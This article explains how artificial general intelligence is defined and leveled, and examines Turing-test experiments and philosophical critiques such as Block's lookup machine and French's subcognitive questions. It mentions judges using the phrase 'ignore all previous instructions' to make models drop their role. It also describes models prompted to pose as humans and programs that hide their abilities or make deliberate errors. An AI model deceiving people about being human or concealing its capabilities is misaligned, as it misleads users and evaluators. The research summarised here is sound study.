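# Levels of Machine General Intelligence: How They Are Defined, Tested and Named

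## What do people mean by artificial general intelligence, and what is a level of it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system at least as capable as people across most cognitive tasks, in practice those that need thought and language but no body. The name distinguishes it from narrow systems such as chess engines, which can beat every human player but do nothing else. Several companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, say they aim to build AGI, and some senior people in the industry say it already exists. Whether they are right depends largely on the definition, because researchers and companies use the term for systems of very different ability and test for them in very different ways. Some researchers have therefore proposed a scale of levels instead of a single threshold.

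### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, where he argued that self-replicating molecular factories and advanced AI could set off a new arms race. He defined "advanced artificial general intelligence" as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that reason with general knowledge, and that can serve in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind.

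Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, criticize Gubrud's definition because they read its phrase about the brain as a requirement for how the machine works inside. Gubrud mostly withdraws that requirement in his next sentences, where he says the systems need not copy the brain or be conscious, so long as they can replace people in jobs from running a mine to flying an aeroplane.

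Computer scientists came to the term separately. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-like abilities, provisionally titled "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. "Strong AI" was also in use, but philosophers already used that phrase in connection with machines having minds. Goertzel asked friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence", unaware of Gubrud's paper. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, dates the suggestion to 2001. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, remembers "2002 or so", and TIME also gives 2002.

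The book's description of AGI, as Burnell and colleagues quote it, requires some self-understanding and self-control, and the ability to solve varied problems and learn to solve ones that were unknown when the system was built. It does not compare the system with people. Goertzel still holds that view. "The human level is an arbitrary point," he told George Musser for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Most later definitions, however, centre on a comparison with humans.

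### Four families of definition

The oldest family of definitions predates the term by decades and is based on whether a machine can pass for human. In Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, as Morris and colleagues describe it, a judge has to "distinguish whether text is produced by another human or by a machine", and a machine passes if judges cannot tell.

A second group of definitions requires human cognitive abilities, whether or not the machine fools anyone. Legg's version, in the wording of Morris and colleagues, is a machine "able to do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do". Demis Hassabis, another of DeepMind's founders, has a stricter definition. According to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, he thinks of AGI as a system with the brain's full range of cognitive abilities.

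Some definitions are based on the work a system can do. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, sets a similar but more detailed bar in its briefing *AGI*, which reserves the term for AI that takes over nearly all non-physical work at an expert's standard, including projects that last months.

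The last family of definitions is about learning. Murray Shanahan, whose 2015 book Morris and colleagues cite, described an AI that is not specialised but "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human". He specifies how much a system must be able to learn, but not how much practice it may need. Other researchers care most about how much practice a system needs. Joscha Bach, an early figure in the AGI community, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would have "read far less than us", yet would learn and reason better. A language model trained on much of the internet could meet OpenAI's definition and still not meet Bach's.

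Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) draw on both generality and performance. Generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given performance, and performance is how well it does a task compared with a stated group of people. A pocket calculator, in Musser's example, is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models were general, though barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that such models were already AGI, because generality is what matters. Morris and colleagues answered that a system that can attempt mathematics but often gets it wrong does not yet perform well enough for its breadth to count.

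### Definition, threshold, benchmark and claim

An employer who advertises for someone fluent in French needs several things to fill the post, and they are easy to confuse with one another.

The employer first needs a definition of fluency, such as the ability to hold a conversation on any everyday subject. Applicants will have this ability in different degrees, so the employer also needs a scale and a threshold, which is the point on the scale that counts as enough. To place applicants on the scale, the employer needs an exam with fixed questions and a marking scheme, which in AI is called a benchmark. Finally, somebody makes the claim that Anna is fluent.

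Any of these can be sound while another is faulty. The definition may be sensible, but the exam may test only grammar and leave out speaking. The exam may be excellent but the pass mark far too low, or Anna may never have taken the exam.

Legg's phrase about the cognitive tasks people can typically do is a definition of AGI. "At least as good as the median skilled adult on most of those tasks" is a threshold. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark in which a system explores unfamiliar interactive environments and has to work out the goal without instructions in words. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip-maker Nvidia, made a claim when he said "AGI has arrived" after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The AGI Society, an association with its own conference and journal, examined that claim and a similar one by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and reported in *Evaluating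 Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold.

Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the benchmark's standard harness (the software around a model during a test) and 99.9% with an adapter that kept the model's reasoning from one request to the next. Even the higher score doesn't establish Huang's claim without a pass mark and some reason to think that exploring small puzzle worlds covers what one means by general intelligence. Having "AGI" in the benchmark's name doesn't provide either.

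### What makes a level more than a label

A label such as "Advanced French" in a school's brochure becomes a level once the school fixes its place in an order, names the people with whom it compares its students, and states what a student must do to enter. "Competent AGI", as defined by Morris and colleagues, meets all three conditions. It lies between "Emerging" and "Expert", its reference group is skilled adults, and a system qualifies by performing at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks.

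The choice of reference group can greatly change how a performance ranks. If someone who has studied French for two years writes an essay in it, the same essay would rank near the top among adults drawn at random from the whole world but near the bottom among adults who grew up in France. For a task such as writing English, Morris and colleagues would compare a system only with adults who are literate and fluent in English.

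Researchers call the reference group, together with its measured results, the human baseline. Burnell and colleagues propose testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, giving them the same tasks, instructions, answer format and tools as the machine. Their paper and the one on levels both come from Google DeepMind and share several authors, but "better than half of people" means something different in each. On a task that few adults have learned, such as programming, the median of a general sample is much easier to beat than the median of people with the skill.

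An entry rule also has to account for uneven ability. Anna might translate a contract without a mistake but struggle to follow a conversation among four people at dinner. AI systems show this unevenness, or jaggedness, to an unusual degree. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* cites Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, on models that solve complex mathematics but struggle with "some very dumb problems". An average score hides such gaps. A system with some gaps can still qualify under a rule that requires "most tasks", but not under one that requires every ability, like Hassabis's. Brockman expects the first AGI to still be jagged, but with a minimum level of ability high enough for almost any intellectual task at a computer.

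### What a test result can prove

Being able to order lunch in French is necessary for fluency but not sufficient, so failing to do it is good evidence that a person isn't fluent, but managing it is poor evidence that she is.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed five tasks as a test of AGI: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines, and turning mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols. Morris and colleagues accept that failing some of these may show that a system is not AGI, but doubt that passing all five would show that it is. Which tasks are necessary also depends on the definition of AGI. Morris and colleagues leave physical tasks out of theirs, so a machine that cannot cook could still meet it. Longer lists of tasks help, but passing them may still not show that a system is AGI. Burnell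 and colleagues divide human cognition into ten broad faculties, and they would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions even about a system in the 99th percentile on all ten, because no practical sample of tasks captures everything that people can do.

A test may also measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. A multiple-choice French exam has low construct validity if candidates can find the answers by elimination. Burnell and colleagues name two common causes of low validity in tests of AI systems: tasks that fail to isolate the ability in question, and test questions that have leaked into the training data.

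*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) compares language models' scores on two earlier versions of ARC-AGI, which many people treat as a test of intelligence, with the same models' rankings on LMArena, which are based on users' preferences between answers. Models with higher ARC-AGI scores did not necessarily rank higher with users. The paper concludes that such scores are a poor guide to general competence. But users may also reward a pleasant tone, so the comparison shows only that the two benchmarks measure different things. It does not establish which of them, if either, tracks general ability.

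### Does "human-level" name a fixed point?

All of this depends on a comparison with people, but Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that there is no fixed human standard to compare against. People differ by culture, schooling and available tools, and nobody has settled which tasks count, how to combine the results, or how much time and computing power to allow. Majumdar adds that even a representative human would not be general in any formal sense, because people are adapted to a narrow range of tasks and routinely fail at others, such as large-scale arithmetic, that are trivial for machines.

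The paper's remedy is to stop treating AGI as a property of a system alone. One should write $\text{AGI}(A \mid \mathcal{T}, \mu, \Pi, B)$, where $A$ is the system, $\mathcal{T}$ the set of tasks, $\mu$ the weight that each task carries, $\Pi$ the measure of performance, and $B$ the budget of computation, memory, practice, time and tools. Overall competence is then a weighted average. For a list of $n$ tasks, one multiplies the score on each task $\tau_i$ by its weight and adds up the results:

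$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mu(\tau_i)\,\Pi(\tau_i, A; B)$$

A system might score 0.9 on familiar office tasks and 0.4 on learning unfamiliar games. Its average would be 0.80 if office tasks carried 80% of the weight and 0.50 if they carried 20%. With a pass mark of 0.7, the same system would pass under the first weighting and fail under the second.

Majumdar proves the general result by putting all the weight on a task the system does well, then all of it on one it does badly. The proof is valid but a little unsatisfying, because nobody would propose either weighting. A further theorem is meant to show that arbitrarily small changes in the weights can overturn a verdict, but its proof needs a change larger than the failure rate the definition already allows. If the definition allows 5% failure, a system well below that limit would still qualify after a 1% change in the weights.

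Under Majumdar's objection, a claim still makes sense once it states the tasks, the weights, the measure and the budget, and a human baseline study states much of this. Other people can check a statement such as "above the median of this sample, on these tasks, under these conditions". Similarly, no two native French speakers are alike and no list contains the whole language, yet an exam board can report how a candidate did against a stated group on a stated paper. People are not fully general, but Legg's definition never required them to be, and Goertzel concedes in his account of the term that no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general.

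Even if two laboratories each state their sample and task set properly, they could reach opposite verdicts on the same system, and a reader would then have to ask whose tasks suit the purpose at hand. The tasks are also incomplete. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues still found large gaps in the available tests of attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking), so the baseline for those abilities was mostly a plan.

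## What does the Turing test measure, and have machines passed it?

In an imitation test such as Turing's, the judge decides what to ask, so the test does not depend on anyone's list of mental abilities. Several language models have passed the Turing test in its usual modern form, in which an untrained judge has five or fifteen minutes to question a machine and a person in writing. Few judges asked anything difficult, so the models had to sound like ordinary people more than they had to reason. A bet that runs until the end of 2029 will be decided by whether a machine can pass a test with hours of questioning.

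### Turing's imitation game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a question about a game. A man and a woman sit in one room. A judge in another room knows them only as X and Y and has to work out which is the woman. The man tries to make the judge answer wrongly, while the woman tries to help the judge, probably best done by telling the truth. Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the judge will be wrong as often as with the man.

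The players type their answers, ideally over a teleprinter, so that voice and appearance play no part in the test. Turing saw little point in giving a thinking machine artificial flesh to make it more human, but he thought that questions and answers could cover almost any field of human endeavour. His sample questions include a request for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a small chess problem, and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The answer to the sum, given after about 30 seconds, is 105621, which is wrong by 100. The error may be deliberate, because Turing writes later in the paper that a machine playing the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose.

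Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about $10^9$ binary digits (125 megabytes) would play the imitation game so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. People often take the 70% figure for a pass mark, but it was part of a forecast about machines around the year 2000. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues point out in *Who are you?* (2026) that his criterion was the comparison with the man. If judges mistook the man for the woman in 35 games out of 100, the machine would have to deceive them in about 35 too.

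Turing did not say how many games to play, who should judge them, or how close the two error rates had to be. He also changed the players in a later passage, where a man takes the woman's part, so it is unclear whether the machine should pass for a woman or simply for a person. He also mentioned a version with only a judge and one witness, called a viva voce, which examiners use to find out whether a student has understood something or merely learnt it by heart.

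### The settings of an imitation test

"The Turing test" therefore now refers to a family of tests. Anyone running one must decide how long the conversation lasts, whether the judge questions one party or compares two, who the judges are, what instructions the machine receives, and what result counts as a pass. Experimenters keep adding variations. For example, *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) mixes several people and several machines in one test.

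The number of parties in a Turing test has a large effect on how well judges do. In the two-party form, the judge questions only one party, has nothing to compare it with, and can err by calling nearly everyone human. Wellyanto and colleagues describe a two-party experiment in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes each. The players were right in 68% of all games, but in only 60% of those against a machine. In the three-party form, the judge questions two parties, knows that exactly one is a machine, and can compare their answers. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) cites earlier three-party experiments in which judges picked out older language models more than 90% of the time.

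The length of the test and the pass rule can matter just as much. In 2014 the organisers of a test with five-minute conversations set the pass mark at 30%, the complement of Turing's 70%, and a chatbot called Eugene Goostman reached it. The Daily Dot explained that this did not settle the much stricter bet between the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (Press and Appearances, 2014) puts the stake of that bet at $20,000 and reports that Kurzweil found the chatbot lacking.

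Under the rules in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002), Kurzweil wins if a computer passes by the end of 2029, and Kapor wins otherwise. Three judges each interview the computer and three people they do not know, by text message, for two hours per candidate. All the candidates may invent their life stories. Each judge then declares every candidate human or machine and ranks the four from least to most human. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three people.

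The ranking condition requires more than a perfect imitation. A machine exactly as convincing as the three people would finish in the top two of four only about half the time, or somewhat more often because ties count in its favour. But the judges' vote is easy to win by luck. If all three judges decided by tossing a coin, at least two would call the computer human half the time. The rules provide for at least three trials in a session but do not state how many the computer must pass. The judges need not be experts, and a committee with one member from each side and a third from the middle ground chooses them as it thinks best.

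Most of the difficulty must therefore come from the test's two-hour length, which gives a judge time to return to an earlier answer, teach the candidate something new or follow one subject until the candidate runs out of things to say. Forecasters on Barnett's Metaculus question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) have still put the chance of a pass at 85%.

### Jones and Bergen's experiment

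Jones and Bergen ran the best-known recent test with two groups of people: 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego, and 158 workers from Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant played eight rounds, four as judge and four as the human witness. The judge saw two conversations side by side, one with a person and one with a machine, and had up to five minutes to question both. The judge then chose the one that seemed human, rated how confident they were and explained the choice. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, with a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes.

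The machines were three language models (GPT-4.5, LLaMA-3.1-405B and the older GPT-4o) and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple written rules. The researchers gave the language models one of two prompts. The plain prompt told the model it would take part in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human. It also supplied the rules, recent news and details the human players would know, such as that term's psychology courses. The persona prompt added a character to play, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. GPT-4o received only the plain prompt.

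A machine's win rate is the share of games in which the judge took it for the human, and therefore took the real person for the machine. The two groups of judges gave these results:

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 185 of 254 (73%) |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 139 of 247 (56%) |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B, plain prompt | 26% | 47% | 47 of 123 (38%) |
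| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 28% | 42% | 50 of 141 (35%) |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 31 of 133 (23%) |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 17% | 25% | 27 of 125 (22%) |

(For GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o with the plain prompt, the paper's text gives 36% and 21%, each about a point away from its own counts.)

ELIZA was included to test the judges, because a win rate near 50% could mean either that the machine was a good imitation or that the judges were not paying attention. The same judges chose the real person over ELIZA about three times in four, so they could evidently spot a poor imitation. But ELIZA's 23% win rate also suggests that a low pass mark proves little. Among the Prolific workers, this 1960s program came within three points of the 30% that was enough to pass in 2014, although the two tests differed in design.

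The persona prompt made a larger difference than the choice between the two leading models. Without it, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Jones and Bergen argue that depending on a prompt does not undermine the pass, because every machine needs some instructions and developers could train the same behaviour into a model. This seems right, but GPT-4.5 passed while playing a particular character. The researchers had chosen that character and the two leading models after trying five prompts and seven models, so the results describe the best combination they had found, not how a typical model performs when asked to seem human.

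### Which win rates differ from 50%?

Suppose that a machine plays 100 games and the judges cannot tell it from a person, so that every verdict is a guess. The machine will win 50 games on average, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{100 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} = 5.$$

If the judges are guessing at random, the machine's number of wins will fall within two standard deviations of the average, between 40 and 60, about 95% of the time. If it wins 39 times or fewer, we can conclude at the usual level of confidence that the judges were able to spot the machine, and if it wins 61 times or more, that they preferred it to the person. Any result in between is compatible with guessing.

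But a result compatible with guessing does not prove that the judges were guessing. If judges could detect a machine slightly better than chance, so that its true win rate was 42%, it would still win between 40 and 60 games in about 70% of such experiments. The range of results compatible with guessing narrows with more games, to about 47% to 53% for 1,000 games. LLaMA with the persona prompt won 49 of its 108 games against undergraduates. Jones and Bergen count this as a pass because it is not significantly below half, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 55%.

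GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt raises the opposite problem. Its 73% win rate is more than seven standard deviations above half, so luck cannot explain it. Every game has one winner, so the real people won only 27% of the time, and reversing every verdict would have given the right answer in 73% of the games. The judges detected a real difference between GPT-4.5 and the people but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

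Strictly speaking, GPT-4.5 was therefore not indistinguishable from a person. Jones and Bergen answer that people also differ in how human they seem to a stranger, so if two people competed as witnesses, one might regularly beat the other. On their view, a machine would only need to seem more human than most people. They add that the human players might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. This is a good defence of the claim that GPT-4.5 can pass for human, but with it they give up the claim that nobody could tell the difference.

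### What the judges asked

The transcripts suggest that these games mostly measure how well a machine handles casual conversation. In 61% of games the judge made small talk about the other party's day or job, and in 50% the judge asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. Only 12% included questions about knowledge or reasoning, a category that includes the chess and arithmetic Turing had imagined. The reasons judges gave most often for their verdicts were style, such as a typo or a casual phrase (27%), and how the conversation flowed (23%). Many judges reported only a gut feeling.

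The most popular approaches were not the most accurate. Judges did worst when they asked about the weather or human experiences, perhaps because the models' training data contain many descriptions of both. They did best when they typed something bizarre or told the other party to ignore all previous instructions, a common trick for making a language model drop its role. Few judges tried either approach, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. Undergraduates asked more logic and mathematics questions than the Prolific workers and were more accurate with almost every approach. They also shared a campus with the human witnesses, so they could ask about the latest slang or where to have lunch.

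One of the most reliable reasons for choosing a witness as the human was that the witness did not know something the judge expected any AI to know. Several judges who chose ELIZA thought it was too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a witness fits the judge's idea of a human and how badly it fits the judge's idea of an AI. Both ideas change as people get used to chatbots, so the same machine might do better or worse with later judges.

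Success in these games falls short of general intelligence. Ben Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models won partly by making humanlike mistakes, and that he does not think such traits are the kind of intelligence Turing had in mind. The same models can answer hard questions, but interrogators did not ask any in most of these games.

### Longer games and better-informed judges

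Five minutes may be too short to detect a machine, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 15-minute conversations, which every pair had to use in full. The 205 Prolific workers whose results they kept played 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. GPT-5, which replaced the withdrawn GPT-4.5, won 59% of its games with the persona prompt, LLaMA won 56% and ELIZA 17%. As before, both language models passed. LLaMA had won 65% of its shorter games against Prolific judges, so the extra time may have helped the judges a little, but a drop that large would occur by chance about one time in nine.

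Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to fail the Turing test in Finland, because Finnish makes up much less of the training data than English and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the formal written language. They had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own prompt for playing a person, based on the description of the experiment that the human players received. Each of 36 judges put written questions to the model and a human participant, and tried to tell which was human. Their final verdicts were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three.

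This partly answers a doubt that Bergen raised in the UC San Diego article, where he suggested that models could seem human but could not work out for themselves how to do so. ChatGPT 5.2 apparently could, given a description of the game. However, the experiment was small, and its result is also compatible with judges being right nearly two thirds of the time over many more games. The test was also less thorough than its length suggests, because the average judge asked only about five questions in games that lasted between 30 and 100 minutes.

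The Finnish judges made much the same mistakes as the American ones. When they relied on language, especially colloquial Finnish, as a sign of a human writer, wrong verdicts outnumbered right ones by 35 percentage points. When they probed for known weaknesses of language models, right verdicts led by 29 points, a result just short of statistical significance. Segersven and Henttonen think the test measures whether an imitator can pass as a member of a particular social group, which depends on how well the judges know what distinguishes its members. People can fail such a test too, and in earlier imitation games even second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

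A judge who knows the person being imitated should be much harder to fool. In an experiment by Wellyanto and colleagues, a language model with access to ten years of one researcher's private messages imitated that researcher in conversations of up to ten minutes. Twenty friends and colleagues acted as judges. They chose the real researcher over the machine in 13 of 20 rounds, and chose the machine over a friend imitating the researcher in 7 of 10. Neither result differs significantly from chance, but with 20 rounds, the judges would have needed 15 correct answers to do significantly better than guessing. They also had to keep to a set topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper, and could not ask about shared memories. The paper also describes a separate study in which acquaintances ranked possible replies by how likely the person was to have written them. Machine imitations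 that did well with strangers failed with these acquaintances.

Other experiments vary what the judge sees or hears. In *The Collective Turing Test*, a 2025 study of online group discussions, participants picked out the discussion between real people 61% of the time, and longer discussions were not significantly easier to judge. Speech seems to be harder for machines to imitate than text. In *Human or Machine?*, a 2026 study of spoken dialogue, human judges were right about 73% of the time. Nine AI models that judged the same recordings averaged 45%, so software is not yet a good substitute for human judges of spoken dialogue. *Inverse Turing Bench*, another 2026 project, turns 557 pairs of Jones and Bergen's text conversations into a benchmark for AI judges.

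Tests with expert judges remain the least explored. Jones and Bergen leave to future work games of an hour or more, judges trained in AI or psychology, and judges who practise with feedback. Segersven and Henttonen recount a test among rock climbers that hints at what such judges might find. The model used climbing slang fluently and got the facts right, but it could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. A judge in the Kurzweil–Kapor bet would have two hours to look for topics like these.

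## Why might a machine pass for human in conversation and still lack general intelligence?

Passing a conversation test shows only that a machine gave acceptable replies to the questions the judges happened to ask. This is true even of the Kurzweil–Kapor bet, in which each of three judges questions the machine for two hours, though many people would call a machine that won it generally intelligent. To conclude that the machine has general intelligence, one must also assume that it would have handled other questions as well, that anything able to do so is intelligent, and that this intelligence extends to most of what people can do. All three assumptions are open to doubt. Failing the test proves even less, because a machine can give itself away by a trait unrelated to intelligence, such as adding too quickly.

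The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, sets out the usual argument for the Turing test as a syllogism. Anything that passes the test gives sensible replies to a judge's remarks, anything that gives sensible replies is intelligent, and so anything that passes is intelligent. He suggests that people who reject the step from sensible replies to intelligence think of intelligence as something like a cold, which a child can fake by coughing and staying in bed because the illness is the germ and not the symptoms. People who accept the step think of intelligence as something like fluency in Italian, which nobody can fake through an hour of perfect conversation.

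### Block's lookup machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block tried to show that a machine could converse intelligently without being intelligent. He first made the conversation test as strong as he could by removing the human judges, who may reject an intelligent machine for its odd style or accept a mindless one such as ELIZA. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that a sensible reply could be defined without a judge, and that intelligence was the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. He then described a machine that would have this capacity but no intelligence.

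Two people can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Suppose that a very large team of programmers writes down every one in which the second party's remarks are sensible, perhaps by imagining how a particular person would reply, and stores the list in a machine. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge replies with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues like this until the hour is up. The machine has a sensible reply to anything the judge might type, but the programmers thought of every reply, and the machine itself has, in Block's words, "the intelligence of a toaster".

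Block compares a machine that searches through stored replies to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. His games look brilliant, but his opponents thought of the moves. Block excludes only processing as crude as this search. He would call Martians intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently from ours, and he doesn't require a machine to think as people do either.

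By "intelligence" Block means thought or reason, which most definitions of AGI do not require. Legg's definition concerns the tasks a machine can do, so a table with a correct answer to every task would meet it, however it worked. Aunt Bertha's table would not. If the judge asked it to balance a chemical equation, it might reply, "Chemistry was never my best subject," which would pass for human but would not balance the equation. For general intelligence, this gap between a sensible reply and a competent one matters more than Block's toaster objection, because it affects every imitation test, whatever the machine has inside. Under a definition based on learning, such as Shanahan's, even a table of correct answers would fall short, because the conversation would not change it.

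### How large would the table have to be?

Block considered the obvious objection that nobody could build such a machine. He cited an estimate of $10^{30}$ grammatical English sentences of 20 words, assumed that $10^{15}$ of them make sense, and allowed 100 sentences for an hour's test. The number of possible conversations is then

$$\left(10^{15}\right)^{100} = 10^{1500},$$

which is far more than the number of particles in the universe.

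Shieber's estimate starts from the information in English text, which is about one bit per character. This means that, given everything written so far, the next character is on average about as uncertain as a coin toss. Each further character doubles the number of likely texts, so an exchange of 500 characters, or about 100 words, allows

$$2^{500} \approx 3 \times 10^{150}$$

conversations. One estimate from physics puts the most information that the universe can hold at about $10^{120}$ bits. Even if each conversation took up a single bit, the table would need more than $10^{30}$ universes. Shieber also gives a much more generous limit of $10^{200}$ bits, which the table would outgrow at about 670 characters, or less than a minute of speech. If that limit were itself too low by a factor of $10^{1000}$, about 4,000 characters would still be enough.

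A programmer could save space by storing only one reply to each remark, as Block suggested. Only the judge's words would then increase the number of possible conversations, so the judge would have to supply all 500 characters, which takes half a minute at 200 words a minute.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, lowers the limit further by counting the time signals need to cross the machine. The longest spoken test that any table could pass falls from 36.6 seconds to 26.9 seconds. For a store one mile in radius that holds a terabit per cubic centimetre, the limit is 5.6 seconds.

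The same arithmetic applies to the models that have passed five-minute tests. LLaMA-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, which at 16 bits each come to about $6.5 \times 10^{12}$ bits, or roughly $2^{43}$. A lookup table of that size could cover only about the first 43 characters from the judge, or about nine words. The model therefore cannot be looking up its replies in a table of all possible conversations.

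Block's answer to calculations of this kind was that he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a single imaginable counterexample refutes such a claim even if nobody could build it. A defender of the test might require that the machine not need an impossibly large memory. But this would concede Block's main point, because the size of a memory is a fact about the inside of the machine and not about its conversation. Shieber accepts the logic but replies that passing a long enough test is still overwhelming evidence that the machine is not a lookup table. He seems to be right on the practical question, since anyone judging an actual machine needs good evidence, not a proof that covers every imaginable universe.

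Shieber's result, however, excludes only pure memorisation, and he says himself that some other argument against the test might succeed. Block thought that a hybrid, combining a fairly small store of conversations with ELIZA's tricks, might do as well as most people, since people misread questions, get bored and ramble. Small talk is also much more predictable than English in general, so a machine could handle much of it with stock replies.

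### From one conversation to all the others

Shieber still has to show that good replies to some questions are evidence of good replies to the rest. He borrows an idea from computer science called an interactive proof, in which a questioner sets unpredictable challenges and the chance of being fooled shrinks with every round. Suppose that a machine can cope with no more than half of all possible lines of questioning. If a judge picks $k$ of them at random, the chance that the machine copes with more than three quarters of those is less than

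$$e^{-k/16}.$$

For 100 lines of questioning the chance is below 1 in 500, and for 1,000 it is below 1 in $10^{27}$.

The guarantee depends on the random choice. A judge who keeps to subjects that the machine handles well will produce an impressive transcript that is no evidence of its general abilities. Shieber compares such a test to a rigged product demonstration. Jones and Bergen's judges mostly made small talk, though not to help the machines, so the mathematics does not justify extending their verdicts to chemistry or law.

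### Questions that only a human could answer

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, the psychologist Robert French (1990) accepted that any machine able to pass the test would be intelligent, but argued that an intelligent machine would almost certainly fail it. He imagined a northern island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there cannot agree on what flight is, so they devise a test. They watch a real seagull on one radar screen and an inventor's machine on another, and certify that the machine can fly only if they can never tell which is which. The test correctly excludes pebbles and soap bubbles, but it also excludes helicopters, jet aircraft and bats. In French's view, the Turing test is likewise a test of specifically human intelligence.

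French would identify the machine by asking what he called subcognitive questions, which reveal the unconscious associations that people acquire by living in a human body and culture. For example, people recognise the word "butter" more quickly if they have just seen "bread". The judge could measure such reaction times in a group of people the day before the test, give both candidates the same task, and choose the one whose times were closer to the group's average as the human.

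If somebody objected that reaction times have nothing to do with intelligence, the judge could instead ask for ratings from 0 to 10 of "Flugblogs" as a name for a breakfast cereal, "Flugly" as a name for a child's teddy bear, dry leaves as a hiding place, or a pen as a weapon. No dictionary contains the answers, and French argued that nobody could program all the necessary associations into a machine that had never fallen off a bicycle or been scratched by a rose. The organisers could not ban such questions either, because ordinary questions draw on the same associations.

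Turney (2002), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, disputed French's claim that a computer without a body could not answer such questions. The claim looks weaker now than it did in 1990, because language models train on a great deal of human writing about roses, bicycles and piles of leaves. In Jones and Bergen's games, questions about human experience were among the least effective at exposing the machine.

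Those judges did not use French's method, which is more demanding because it compares each candidate's answers with a survey. But if people rate dry leaves 4 on average, one person may well rate them 7, while a model trained on the writing of millions might answer 4. Over many questions, the machine's answers could be closer to the average than the human's, and French's judge would then mistake the machine for the human.

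His broader point still holds, because it needs only one example of an intelligent being that fails the test. Turing himself granted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but differs greatly from what a person does. He called this a strong objection, but thought it need not trouble anyone if a machine did pass. People can fail too. Most of those who competed against GPT-4.5 with its persona prompt did, and nobody concluded that they lacked general intelligence.

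### Hiding superior ability

To pass for human, a machine has to hide any ability that exceeds a person's. In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford describe a program that won the Loebner competition, a chatbot contest modelled on Turing's test. It sometimes mistyped a word on purpose, then corrected it at human typing speed. They write that researchers who try to make machines pass for human will produce "an artificial con artist" rather than an artificial intelligence. Some judges in the same competition mistook a woman for a machine because she wrote long, informative, well-composed paragraphs.

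An imitation test cannot place a system above human level, and it may not show where within the human range the system belongs. Suppose one machine can do in writing only what an average adult can do, while another can also prove theorems that have defeated every mathematician. To pass, the more capable machine must behave like the less capable one, so the judges will give both the same verdict.

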